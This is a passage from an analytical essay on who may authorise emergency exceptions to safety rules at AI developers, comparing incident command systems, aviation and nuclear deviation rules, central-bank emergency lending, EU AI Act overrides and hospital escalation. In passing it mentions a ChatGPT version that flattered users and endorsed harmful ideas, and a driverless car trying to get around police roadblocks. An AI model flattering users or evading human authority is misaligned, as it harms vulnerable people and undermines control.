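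The programme produced the Incident Command System (ICS). California's fire agencies agreed on its terms and procedures in 1976. By 1981 the major agencies in Southern California were using it widely, and increasingly for emergencies other than fires.

Under ICS, one incident commander sets the objectives and directs the response. The first responder to arrive must take command, so somebody is in charge from the start, even if a more senior person takes over later. *NIMS Management Characteristic*, training material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, states that as the response grows, each person reports to only one supervisor. Each supervisor should have about five subordinates, though this ratio is only a guideline. When command changes hands, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, and everyone working on the incident should hear about the change.

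A fire chief can usually take command at a house fire because the job already includes that authority. For a bigger or more complicated incident, an elected official, agency head or chief executive may have to delegate more authority. FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview* recommends doing this in a document that states the legal and financial limits, the reporting duties and the conditions for handing over command. FEMA's one-page sample letter has a space to name someone who will represent the signing official whenever that official isn't immediately available. Most of the AI companies' published safety policies don't provide for a deputy. The official who delegates the authority keeps ultimate responsibility for the incident.

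Some incidents fall under several agencies at once, such as a chemical spill that flows from one county into another. FEMA's *Unified Command* describes how the agencies can manage these incidents without a single commander. They jointly approve a set of objectives, and each keeps its own legal authority. This avoids an argument over who outranks whom, but if the agencies can't agree on the objectives, nobody at the command post can settle the disagreement.

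The sample letter gives the commander full authority only "within the framework of agency policy and direction". A commander can send crews up a hillside and spend money on aircraft, but the appointment doesn't suspend the agency's rules. A company that copies ICS therefore still has to decide whether the person giving orders in an emergency can order a permissive override.

### How Google adapted it

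Software outages also bring together people who may never have worked with one another, often in the middle of the night. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from its book on running large services, illustrates the problem with an invented outage. An engineer, Mary, is trying to repair a failing service while executives demand to know when it will be back. Malcolm, whom a colleague has phoned for advice, installs a fix without telling her. The remaining servers restart with his change and crash.

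Google's version of ICS is meant to prevent uncoordinated changes like Malcolm's. The incident commander coordinates the response, assigns roles and keeps any that nobody else has taken. An operations lead runs the repair, and only the operations team may change the system. A communications lead deals with executives and customers. Someone in a planning role records, among other duties, how the system has departed from its normal state so that staff can reverse the changes later. That record would be very useful after a permissive override. If someone turns off a safeguard overnight, it may well stay off because the morning staff don't know about it.

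The handover of command is deliberately explicit. The outgoing commander says "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly accepts.

Google also wants engineers to declare incidents early. One of its teams does so if it needs a second team's help, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved the problem. These conditions suit services that stop working, so they would probably have missed the heater retailer's agent, which kept running.

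### Does incident command work?

Google reports that planning and practising its system reduced the average time to recovery, but it gives no figures. The cases in Google's *Incident Response* provide more evidence.

On 22 May 2017, a developer noticed that a new version of Google Assistant, the software in Google's smart speakers, was requesting voice-recognition files far too often. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. His team blamed a known bug, obtained a higher limit on file requests and resumed the release. By the first weekend of June, the new version was on every device and half of users' requests were failing. The team never declared an incident, and Google thinks that declaring one would have brought the right people together sooner.

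The developer's first decision was good, and he seems to have needed nobody's permission to make it. The damage came from restarting before anyone understood the fault. Google's review concludes that, after its first fix, the team should have waited until it understood the cause. A commander with control over the restart might have insisted on waiting.

In another case, an engineer declared an incident 25 minutes after the first alert, when customers in Europe could not create new groups of servers. A more experienced colleague later took command and assigned formal roles, but the failure still lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, and 41 people joined the chat. Google believes the team could have ended it about two hours earlier with a tool for returning all the suspect software to a known good state before anyone knew the exact cause. Putting the right person in charge doesn't help much if that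 person lacks the tools to stop the failure.

These are a company's own examples, with no comparison group. Even a full count of incidents would be hard to interpret, because engineers are more likely to declare an incident when the problem is serious, and serious problems take longer to fix.

Researchers have long disagreed about how well the incident command system (ICS) works in disasters. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied nine US disasters and found ICS to be a partial solution. It worked best when its users belonged to the same community and faced demands that were routine for them, and they doubted that the government's plan to use it for every kind of disaster would succeed. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017) attributes the disagreement partly to the size of the disasters researchers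 chose to study and partly to how well each organisation had implemented the system.

ICS probably helps a single AI company whose engineers know each other and rehearse. PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, recreates failures every week with a trainee in command, according to its contribution to Google's chapter. The evidence is much weaker for an emergency involving a developer, a cloud company, several hundred customers and a government department that have never practised together. Anomalies are also, by definition, not routine, so I would not expect ICS to work as well in such an emergency as it does at a house fire.

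### When operators may break the rules

Two American regulations address the question that ICS leaves open. The first, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes one person directly responsible for an aircraft and gives that person final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency".

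A pilot with smoke in the cabin can leave an assigned altitude without asking first, but can't break rules unrelated to getting everyone down safely. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *Emergency Procedures* (2015). The pilot must send a written report only if the head of the agency requests one.

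The rule for nuclear plants is stricter. A plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which limit how the staff may run the reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations allows reasonable action that departs from these in an emergency, but only if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety. There must also be no immediately apparent action that complies with the licence and gives adequate or equivalent protection. At an operating reactor, a licensed senior operator, or someone above that rank, must approve the departure in advance.

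| | Pilot in command | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The pilot | A licensed senior operator or a superior |
| Trigger | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | An immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate compliant action apparent |
| What they may set aside | The general flight rules | Licence conditions and technical specifications |
| How far they may go | As far as the emergency requires | Reasonable action |
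| Report to the regulator | In writing, on request | Within one hour |

Both texts let a qualified person close to the danger decide without the regulator's permission. Both also require an immediate need for the departure from the rules, rather than listing approved emergencies, which makes sense because the regulators couldn't have written a complete list. The authority lasts as long as the emergency requires the departure, with no fixed time limit.

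The aviation and nuclear rules differ most in what happens afterwards. The FAA may never learn of a pilot's deviation unless it has a reason to ask. A Code of Federal Regulations provision on notifications requires nuclear plants to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a departure from the rules within an hour, and plants must also cover it in a later written report. The nuclear approach looks better for AI, because people outside an AI company can't see that someone has skipped a test, whereas an aircraft that suddenly dives shows up on radar.

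Requiring people to look for a compliant action first is also preferable because it gives some protection against pressure to lift safeguards. A pilot who breaks a rule foolishly may die in the crash, and a reactor operator works inside the plant. But an AI engineer who lifts a safeguard is unlikely to be among those harmed, and may have a manager asking for the service to be restored by morning.

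The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's text doesn't fully settle who decides. Some people in the industry wondered whether a plant's emergency director needed a senior operator's agreement. *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice from the Commission, says that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and that they need neither an operator's licence nor an operator's consent. Plants may choose to require the operator's agreement as well.

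This respects the chain of command, but it lets the less expert person decide. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a vice president approving an untested fix without the agreement of the engineer who knows why the test exists. A company would do better to require approval from both, at least when both are available.

The NRC also has a separate procedure for exceptions that aren't emergencies. Sometimes following the licence would force a reactor to shut down without making anyone safer. In that case, the plant can't use the emergency rule, but the commission can decide not to enforce the requirement, as its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains. Operators can therefore act alone to protect the public but must ask the regulator if they only want to avoid a pointless shutdown. AI developers have no such outside body to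 ask about most of their deployment rules, so when a rule's only drawback is its expense, the company that would profit from an exception also decides whether to grant it.

### Driverless cars without a captain

In an aircraft, the person at the controls also has the legal authority to depart from the rules. A driverless taxi has no such person aboard. The company can redirect the car, the police control the road, and the state decides whether the company may operate there.

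On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses and darkened traffic lights across the city. Cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped in the streets and at junctions and held up traffic behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at about the same time that they piled up and the cars waited. Requesting confirmation is sensible for one car, but when hundreds do it together, each worker has far more than five subordinates.

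Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they could proceed with less help. A fire commander does roughly the same by delegating decisions to crews. This seems reasonable at a four-way stop, which human drivers also handle without help. But when AI agents need confirmation before deleting a customer's records, the company should probably let the queue of requests grow or stop the agents from starting new jobs.

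A California law that took effect in July 2026 gives emergency officials a more direct power. They can send a driverless car company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The officials declare the emergency and set its scope, and the company redirects the cars, so a firefighter doesn't have to know how the cars work or which engineer is on duty.

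During the blackout, the message could have kept more cars from driving into the affected streets, but a car already waiting at a dark junction for a remote worker might have been unable to follow it.

The state's own power over permits is slower and broader. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Fortune reported that month. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets.

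The scope of the ban fitted the problem much better than that of the June order against Anthropic, because the state restricted only the roads where the cars had gone wrong. The patrol cars are the more worrying part. Officers who block a road have clear legal authority, and human drivers generally understand what a row of police cars means. But the officers had no control over the software, so in practice their authority depended on the car recognising them.

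A unified command could bring the company, the police and the state together during a long emergency, but setting one up would take far too long when a car is already approaching a roadblock. So the three have to agree on signals beforehand and test that the cars obey them.

### What an AI developer's commander could decide

Suppose an AI developer wrote a letter like FEMA's for the engineer who takes command at night. It could safely let that person do several things alone:

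- declare an incident and call in staff
- freeze all other changes to the affected model
- suspend a customer's account or an internal agent
- go back to the last version that passed its tests

Each of these either affects a limited group or returns the system to a state the company has already examined. Withdrawing a model from everyone is harder to decide at that level, because hospitals and other businesses may depend on it. The letter could still allow a withdrawal in defined circumstances when the chief executive can't be reached. Without such a clause, the engineer has to guess whether they will be praised or punished for acting.

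However long an incident lasts, its commander shouldn't have the authority to make some decisions, such as rewriting the frontier safety policy or declaring a model with a newly discovered hacking ability safe enough to release. Those decisions can wait for the people who normally make them.

The commander also cannot make decisions that belong to another organisation. During the July break-in, for example, a commander at OpenAI had no authority over Hugging Face's servers, and the two companies could hardly form a unified command before they knew they were dealing with the same incident.

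The clause on permissive overrides would be the hardest to write, and the nuclear rule is a good starting point. At the heater retailer, switching off the whole agent would avoid releasing anything untested, but it wouldn't protect customers as well as the corrected text would. The duty manager could therefore release the text after a colleague spends five minutes checking it, and report the decision within the hour.

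The flattering version of ChatGPT is harder to judge. If OpenAI's staff skipped the usual tests to change its instructions that Sunday night, the justification would have to be that another day of flattery was too dangerous. It probably wasn't for most users, but it might have been for somebody in a mental health crisis whose worst ideas the model was endorsing. The nuclear wording wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but it would require whoever approved the change to explain which danger could not wait until Monday.

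## What does the lender of last resort show about relaxing rules?

Central banks have been granting exceptions under pressure for about two centuries. Normally, a bank that runs out of cash and can't borrow more has to close. In a panic, this would close sound banks too, because lenders hoard cash and refuse good and bad borrowers alike. The central bank therefore lends when nobody else will. But a bank that expects this help has less reason to keep enough cash. Similarly, an AI developer that expects permission to skip a test has less reason to leave time for it.

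### Bagehot's rule

Walter Bagehot, a British journalist, gave the classic advice for lenders of last resort in *Lombard Street* (1873), his book about London's money market. Economists have since summarized it as lending freely in a panic, at a high interest rate, to solvent borrowers with good security. A solvent borrower owns more than it owes, even if it has no cash today.

Lending freely is meant to stop a panic. Bagehot thought that if the Bank of England turned away someone with good security, the news would spread alarm through the market within half an hour. In 1825 the Bank cut its lending to protect its own reserve. Credit almost stopped, and the Bank had to reverse course and lend in ways it never had before. In 1866 it lent £13 million within days after a big finance house collapsed. It had started with a reserve of less than £6 million, and the government had to help.

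Free lending alone would encourage banks to rely on rescue, so the other two conditions, a high rate and good security, have to discourage it. Bagehot described the high rate as a "heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", which anyone borrowing merely as a precaution would have to pay. The demand for good security makes a bank's access to help depend on how carefully it behaved before the panic, because a bank that has filled its books with doubtful loans has nothing to pledge. Bagehot saw little danger in refusing unsound borrowers, because there were few of them.

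*Bagehot for beginners*, by Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini, found that as the Bank of England expanded its emergency lending in the mid-19th century, its exposure to borrowers who might default fell. This is only one institution in one period, but it suggests that a lender can be generous in an emergency without taking on more risk if it insists on good security.

The difference between lacking cash and lacking assets is useful for AI too. The heater retailer's corrected text was probably sound, but there wasn't time to run its tests. A text that had already failed those tests would be like an insolvent bank, and releasing it quickly wouldn't fix its faults.

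### The Federal Reserve's emergency loans

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's main emergency lending power comes from section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932. At least five members of the Fed's board must vote to use it, and only in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Until 2010 the Fed could lend to almost any person or company this way, and in 2008 it used the power to support the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Congress then added conditions, which appear in the text that the Federal Reserve publishes:

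- The Fed may lend only through a programme with broad eligibility, and may not set one up to save a particular company.
- Insolvent companies may not borrow.
- The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance.
- Within seven days of authorising help, the Fed must send two congressional committees its justification and the names of the recipients, followed by updates every 30 days.

The Federal Reserve (2015) set out the details in a regulation. At least five borrowers must be eligible for each programme, and the Fed can't get around the ban on rescues by grouping several failing firms together. The Fed reviews each programme at least every six months, and a programme ends after a year unless five board members and the Treasury secretary agree to renew it.

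A borrower's chief executive can certify in writing that the company is solvent, which saves time in a crisis. If the certificate knowingly misstates something material, the loan falls due immediately and the Fed refers the matter to law enforcement. According to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* (2024), when some board members are absent, those available can approve a loan if there are at least two of them.

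The regulation also requires a penalty rate, without setting a number. The rate must be higher than the market rate in normal times while still making cash available in a crisis. Suppose the market rate for a certain kind of loan is usually 3% and rises to 9% in a panic. An emergency loan at 5% is cheap during the panic but expensive once the market rate returns to 3%, so borrowers have a reason to repay it without anyone ordering them to.

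The Fed's Bank Term Funding Program shows what happens if a lender of last resort charges too little. The Fed created it on 12 March 2023, during a run on regional banks, and offered loans of up to a year at a rate tied to the market. Late that year market rates fell because traders expected the Fed to cut its own rates. By 24 January 2024, Bloomberg reported, a bank could borrow from the programme at 4.88% and earn 0.52 percentage points more by depositing the money back at the Fed. On a $1 billion loan, that would be a profit of about $5.2 million a year.

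Banks noticed, and their borrowing reached $168 billion that month, more than double the $74 billion that GAO's *Bank Regulation* recorded in April 2023, soon after the panic. The Federal Reserve (2024) then raised the rate on new loans to at least the rate it paid on deposits, and confirmed that the programme would stop lending on 11 March as planned. The expiry date was a useful backup because the interest rate had been badly designed.

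### Two failed banks in one weekend

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures US bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must handle the failure in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so customers with larger deposits can lose money. An exception for systemic risk, meaning a threat to the financial system as a whole, lets the FDIC protect those customers.

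Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary then decides after consulting the president, and must tell Congress within three days. Banks must repay any loss through a special charge, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, must review every use. A recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision of the bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). This seems a good addition because emergencies often begin with earlier neglect.

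California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and New York regulators closed Signature Bank two days later. About 88% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and 67% of Signature's were uninsured. Over the weekend, officials learned of runs at other banks and feared that businesses would be unable to pay their staff. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reports that both boards voted unanimously for the exception and that the Treasury secretary invoked it on Sunday. The process took roughly two days, so an exception that requires several bodies to agree can still be useful in an emergency.

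GAO thinks the decision probably helped prevent further instability, but it couldn't separate the decision's effect from that of the Fed's new lending programme, which began the same day. The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful. It points out that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation, and that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers".

Protecting the uninsured deposits at the two failed banks cost an estimated $16.7 billion, which the FDIC charged to 110 banks with large uninsured deposits of their own. The rescue covered the failed banks' large depositors, including many that had kept far more than $250,000 in one account, but not the banks' shareholders or managers. Under Bagehot's rule, whoever gets the exception pays for it, but in this case banks that had not failed paid much of the cost.

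### Do banks take more risks when they expect a rescue?

Economists call this problem moral hazard, which means that people protected from losses take greater risks. It is hard to measure because governments mostly rescue banks already in trouble, and a bank can get into trouble through bad luck as well as risk-taking.

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) avoids this problem by using regional political factors that affected whether a troubled German bank received help but not how much risk it took. In data from 1995 to 2006, the chance of serious distress was 6.6% for banks with low expectations of rescue and 9.4% for banks whose expectations were two standard deviations higher.

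German savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001 after a lawsuit. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that the banks then cut off their riskiest borrowers. The average loan fell by an estimated 17.5%, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest.

A safety net can also make banks more careful. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) describes a paper on banks between 1994 and 2015, which found that greater reliance on insured deposits generally went with lower risk-taking or made no difference. One explanation is that a banker with a stable supply of deposits is under less pressure to chase profits. Whether a safety net makes banks more or less careful probably depends a great deal on the supervision that comes with it.

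In *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, an earlier version of the German research, Dam and Koetter (2011) looked at that supervision. They found that measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, weakened the link between expected rescue and risk-taking. Financial penalties helped somewhat, but warnings did not reduce moral hazard. This is discouraging for AI, because the usual consequence of departing from a developer's safety policy is that the next report describes the departure.

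In Dam and Koetter's model, a regulator can't credibly promise to let a bank fail, so it tries to keep banks guessing about which ones it will save. This would be a poor approach for AI, because a duty manager who has to guess whether a company permits emergency fixes may delay an urgent one. Bagehot's approach of making exceptions predictable but attaching a penalty is better, provided the penalty is large enough to matter.

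Strict conditions have a weakness of their own, which is that officials may find an easier route. Michael Ohlrogge, a legal scholar, found that uninsured depositors lost money in 63% of US bank failures between 1992 and 2007, but in only 6% over the following 15 years. Yet the FDIC had used the formal exception for just two failed banks, the pair in March 2023. (Its five earlier uses, in 2008 and 2009, involved banks that were still open or wider support programmes.)

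Ohlrogge argues that the FDIC had been rescuing depositors under the ordinary least-cost rule, even when this wasn't the cheapest option. He admits he can't prove it, partly because the FDIC keeps its cost calculations secret. If he is right, the formal exception was well guarded but rarely needed. An AI developer could similarly avoid requesting an exception by deciding that a weakened safeguard still meets the standard.

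### Permissive overrides in AI law

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it into service. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority allow a particular system into use while the assessment is still under way. The authority needs an exceptional reason, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and must conclude that the system meets the Act's safety requirements. This last condition resembles Bagehot's demand for good collateral, because only a system the authority judges sound gets more time to complete the assessment.

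In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using the system first and request authorisation during or after use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

Article 5(3) sets a firmer deadline for police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Act bans this use except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent attack. Even then, a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, officers can begin without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete everything.

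Having to discard the results removes most of the benefit of declaring an unjustified emergency. Some benefit remains, because officers who have watched a suspect enter a building will still remember which building it was. But of all the permissive overrides in AI law, these two come closest to penalizing the user for an unjustified exception.

The American rules are looser. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires civilian agencies to test and monitor AI that seriously affects people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review.

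| Exception | Who grants it | Grounds | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | The system must meet the Act's requirements; permission is temporary |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(3), urgent cases | Court or independent authority, after police begin | Justified urgency | Application within 24 hours; deletion after a refusal |
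| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Written risk assessment; report to OMB |
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | Legal review |

The first ground in M-25-21 is sensible and would fit the heater recall well, because following the rule in that case made people less safe. The second worries me, though perhaps it should worry a busy agency less.

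The memorandum doesn't require an emergency for a waiver, so an agency could describe a missed deadline as an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer who grants the waiver is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Directive 3000.09 leaves the decision to much more senior officials and keeps the legal review, although a lawful weapon can still fail to work properly.

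### When a rival releases first

Some developers have written exceptions for themselves. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

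The argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint achieves less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. Customers may move to the less careful company, which then has more money to build the next model.

The argument against OpenAI's clause is that it creates moral hazard across the industry. If every developer may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company can lower everybody's standards. Developers would also have a reason to judge their rivals' safeguards unfavourably. OpenAI decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met. The clause also has no expiry date, so a temporary response to one release could easily outlast the model that prompted it.

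Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause that came with unusual obligations. If the company lowered its safeguards for this reason, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The July 2026 version instead requires advance approval by the board and trust. This is a better check on the decision, but the company has little more to do once it has approval.

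### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over who may lift a supplier's limits on its product led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued over the label in March 2026.

The military already relied on the model by then. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, cites reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting tool, during operations against Iran.

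The Pentagon was asking for permanent freedom, which goes well beyond an emergency exception. But a customer that doubts it could get an exception in time has good reason to want permanent freedom. If a missile is on its way and a contract forbids the quickest way of stopping it, officers can't phone the company first. The company can't see the classified intelligence, and nobody elected its managers. The government at least answers to courts, Congress and voters, and the law already restricts what it may do with weapons and surveillance.

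Anthropic's case starts with what a supplier knows about its product. ARI warns that AI models can give confident wrong answers in conditions unlike their training. A model trained on aerial images of Houston, for example, might do badly on images of Russia. Emergencies are often unfamiliar, so a commander may most want to lift a limit when the model is least reliable. A limit also does little to constrain a customer that can cancel it by declaring its own emergency. And a private company can normally decline to sell something for a use it thinks is wrong.

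Congress could settle the question for both sides. ARI proposes a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to react very quickly would be exempt. This handles the missile better than a telephone call does, because the exemption is in place before any launch. The waiver is harder to defend, because a commander in battle has the best view of the danger but also the strongest reason to set the rule aside. Five seconds may also be too short for a person to question the target before pressing the button.

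Limits also need careful wording. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) criticises the popular requirement for a "human in the loop" because it doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough. If a contract used the phrase, the two sides could end up arguing over whether they needed an exception.

Congress is too slow to lift a limit during an attack, but it can decide beforehand which limits apply and what the exceptions are. The military should then decide whether the facts fit an exception, since it has the intelligence and the responsibility. The supplier can refuse before it signs, but it shouldn't be able to withdraw a function in the middle of an operation. Nor should the customer be able to cancel an agreed limit alone.

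Refusing before signing only works as a safeguard if a company can do it without serious harm to its business. The supply-chain label made refusal damaging for Anthropic, and other suppliers will have noticed. The government has a legitimate interest in not depending on a company that won't meet its needs, but it can protect that interest by buying from another supplier.

### What could a penalty rate for AI look like?

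A developer that gets permission to skip a test usually gains from it, because its product reaches customers sooner. A regulator could charge a fee for each day the exception lasts, as the equivalent of Bagehot's high interest rate, but the fee would have to take roughly all of the extra profit. If an early launch earns a company $10 million a day and the fee is $1 million a day, the company will ask for as many exceptions as it can get. To set the fee, the regulator would have to work out how much of the company's profit came from the exception.

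Charges that don't involve money may be easier to set:

- The developer can offer the untested version only to a limited number of users until it completes the test.
- It can't launch another model until then.
- It pays for an outside examiner to check the results.
- The executive who asked for the exception certifies that there is no known reason to think the system unsafe, and loses that year's bonus if the statement was knowingly false.

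The ban on launching another model is most like interest, because its burden grows the longer the developer delays. It also gives the people working on the next model a reason to get the old test finished. The certificate draws on the Fed's rule on solvency, and the German evidence suggests that consequences for managers work better than another warning to the company.

A penalty can also be too harsh. Banks sometimes avoid borrowing from a central bank because they fear looking weak, and staff at an AI company might avoid a necessary exception for similar reasons. Fining the heater retailer for correcting dangerous advice on a Saturday night would be absurd, because skipping the trial benefits its customers much more than the retailer. The penalty should therefore depend on who benefits, and an urgent safety fix should carry no penalty unless the company leaves the untested text in place.

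A central bank sets the terms for its borrowers, but an AI developer would for now be imposing the penalty on itself. A board could still impose the launch ban, and a large customer could write one into its contract. At the retailer, it might be enough to require the duty manager's team to run the skipped trial on Monday before it releases anything else.

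## What does clinical escalation show about who may raise the alarm?

A patient on an ordinary hospital ward can become dangerously ill over several hours without anyone noticing, while the nurses are busy with other people and the doctor in charge is in an operating theatre. Traditionally, a worried nurse called a junior doctor, who examined the patient and might then call someone more senior. Each step took time, and anyone along the way could decide that nothing was wrong.

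Hospitals have since introduced scores that show when a patient is getting worse, and emergency teams that come without the treating doctor's permission. England has also given families a phone number to call.

### Scoring a patient

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. Nurses measure breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. Each measurement scores 0 points if normal and up to 3 if far from normal, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more. A total of 5 or more requires an urgent review by staff competent to treat acutely ill patients, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills has to assess the patient.

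Suppose a woman is developing an infection while recovering from an abdominal operation. The points in brackets follow the college's chart, which *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* reproduces.

| Measurement | 2 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 6:30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 (0) | 22 (2) | 22 (2) |
| Blood oxygen | 95% (1) | 94% (1) | 96% (0) |
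| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 (1) | 104 (1) | 104 (1) |
| Pulse | 96 (1) | 108 (1) | 108 (1) |
| Alertness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.8 °C (0) | 38.4 °C (1) | 38.4 °C (1) |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 7 |

None of the 6 p.m. measurements is alarming alone, but together they require an urgent review. Half an hour later the patient's blood oxygen reading is better, but her score has risen to 7 because she now needs extra oxygen to reach that level.

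Staff can override the score in either direction. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports concern that reviewing every patient who scores 5 would overwhelm on-call doctors. Some hospitals therefore let senior ward nurses decide not to escalate a high score, such as when the patient already has a treatment plan. Nurses can also call for help when a low-scoring patient worries them.

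### Emergency teams and the MERIT trial

According to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), the first medical emergency team began work at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1989. These teams, also called rapid response teams, bring intensive care staff to the ward. *Using Medical Emergency Teams to detect preventable adverse events* reports that any staff member at the Ottawa Hospital can call the team at any hour. The caller doesn't need to know what is wrong with the patient, because the team works that out and starts treatment.

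MERIT, the first randomised trial of such teams, took place in 23 Australian hospitals. After two months of baseline measurements, 12 hospitals introduced a team and 11 kept their existing cardiac arrest teams. Staff at those 12 hospitals had four months of lectures, videos and reminders, and wore ID badges listing the criteria for calling the team. For the next six months, the researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

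Hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of the three bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, think the trial was probably too small. Its planners expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30% improvement, but bad outcomes were rarer and hospitals varied more than they had expected. The trial's researchers later estimated that they would have needed over 100 hospitals.

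Staff also didn't call the teams often. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went into intensive care, only 30% had a call to the team. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff and then had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients. Long-term deaths among those patients fell, but data from one hospital can't show that the extra calls were the reason.

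Later reviews are more favourable but not conclusive. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, found only two randomised trials among nearly 5,000 studies, according to *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*. One was MERIT, and the other, of a nurse-led service, found fewer deaths in hospital. Difonzo cites more recent analyses that pooled many studies and found fewer deaths and fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care, but most of that evidence comes from weaker study designs. Only five of the 29 studies collected in *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) were randomised trials or used one of the better alternatives. The teams probably save some lives, but only if someone calls them.

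### Why staff don't call

In nine studies that Difonzo reviewed, between 21% and 57% of patients who met the criteria for a call had a late one or none, with delays of 15 minutes to 24 hours. In one of the studies, 15% of patients with a late call died in hospital, compared with 8% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because patients whose decline is hard to recognise are also harder to treat. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports that one institution examined 144 serious adverse events and found that staff had followed the whole escalation protocol in only 12. Staff may follow the protocol more often in general, because these were all cases that had gone badly.

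Better monitoring doesn't necessarily fix this. Difonzo describes a study in which staff failed to call the team for 81% of patients on automated monitors, compared with 53% of those they checked in the traditional way. The monitors may simply have recorded warning signs that nurses would have missed, but staff still didn't call the team.

Staff give several reasons for not calling:

- **Hierarchy.** In a survey of Canadian nurses, 76% would tell the responsible doctor before calling the team. In another study, 62% of nurses named the covering doctor as the main barrier.
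- **Fear of blame.** About 15% of the Canadian nurses feared criticism. *Midwives’ experiences of performing maternal observations and escalating concerns* cites research in which nurses delayed a call until they had checked with senior colleagues, because they didn't want a reprimand or to look foolish.
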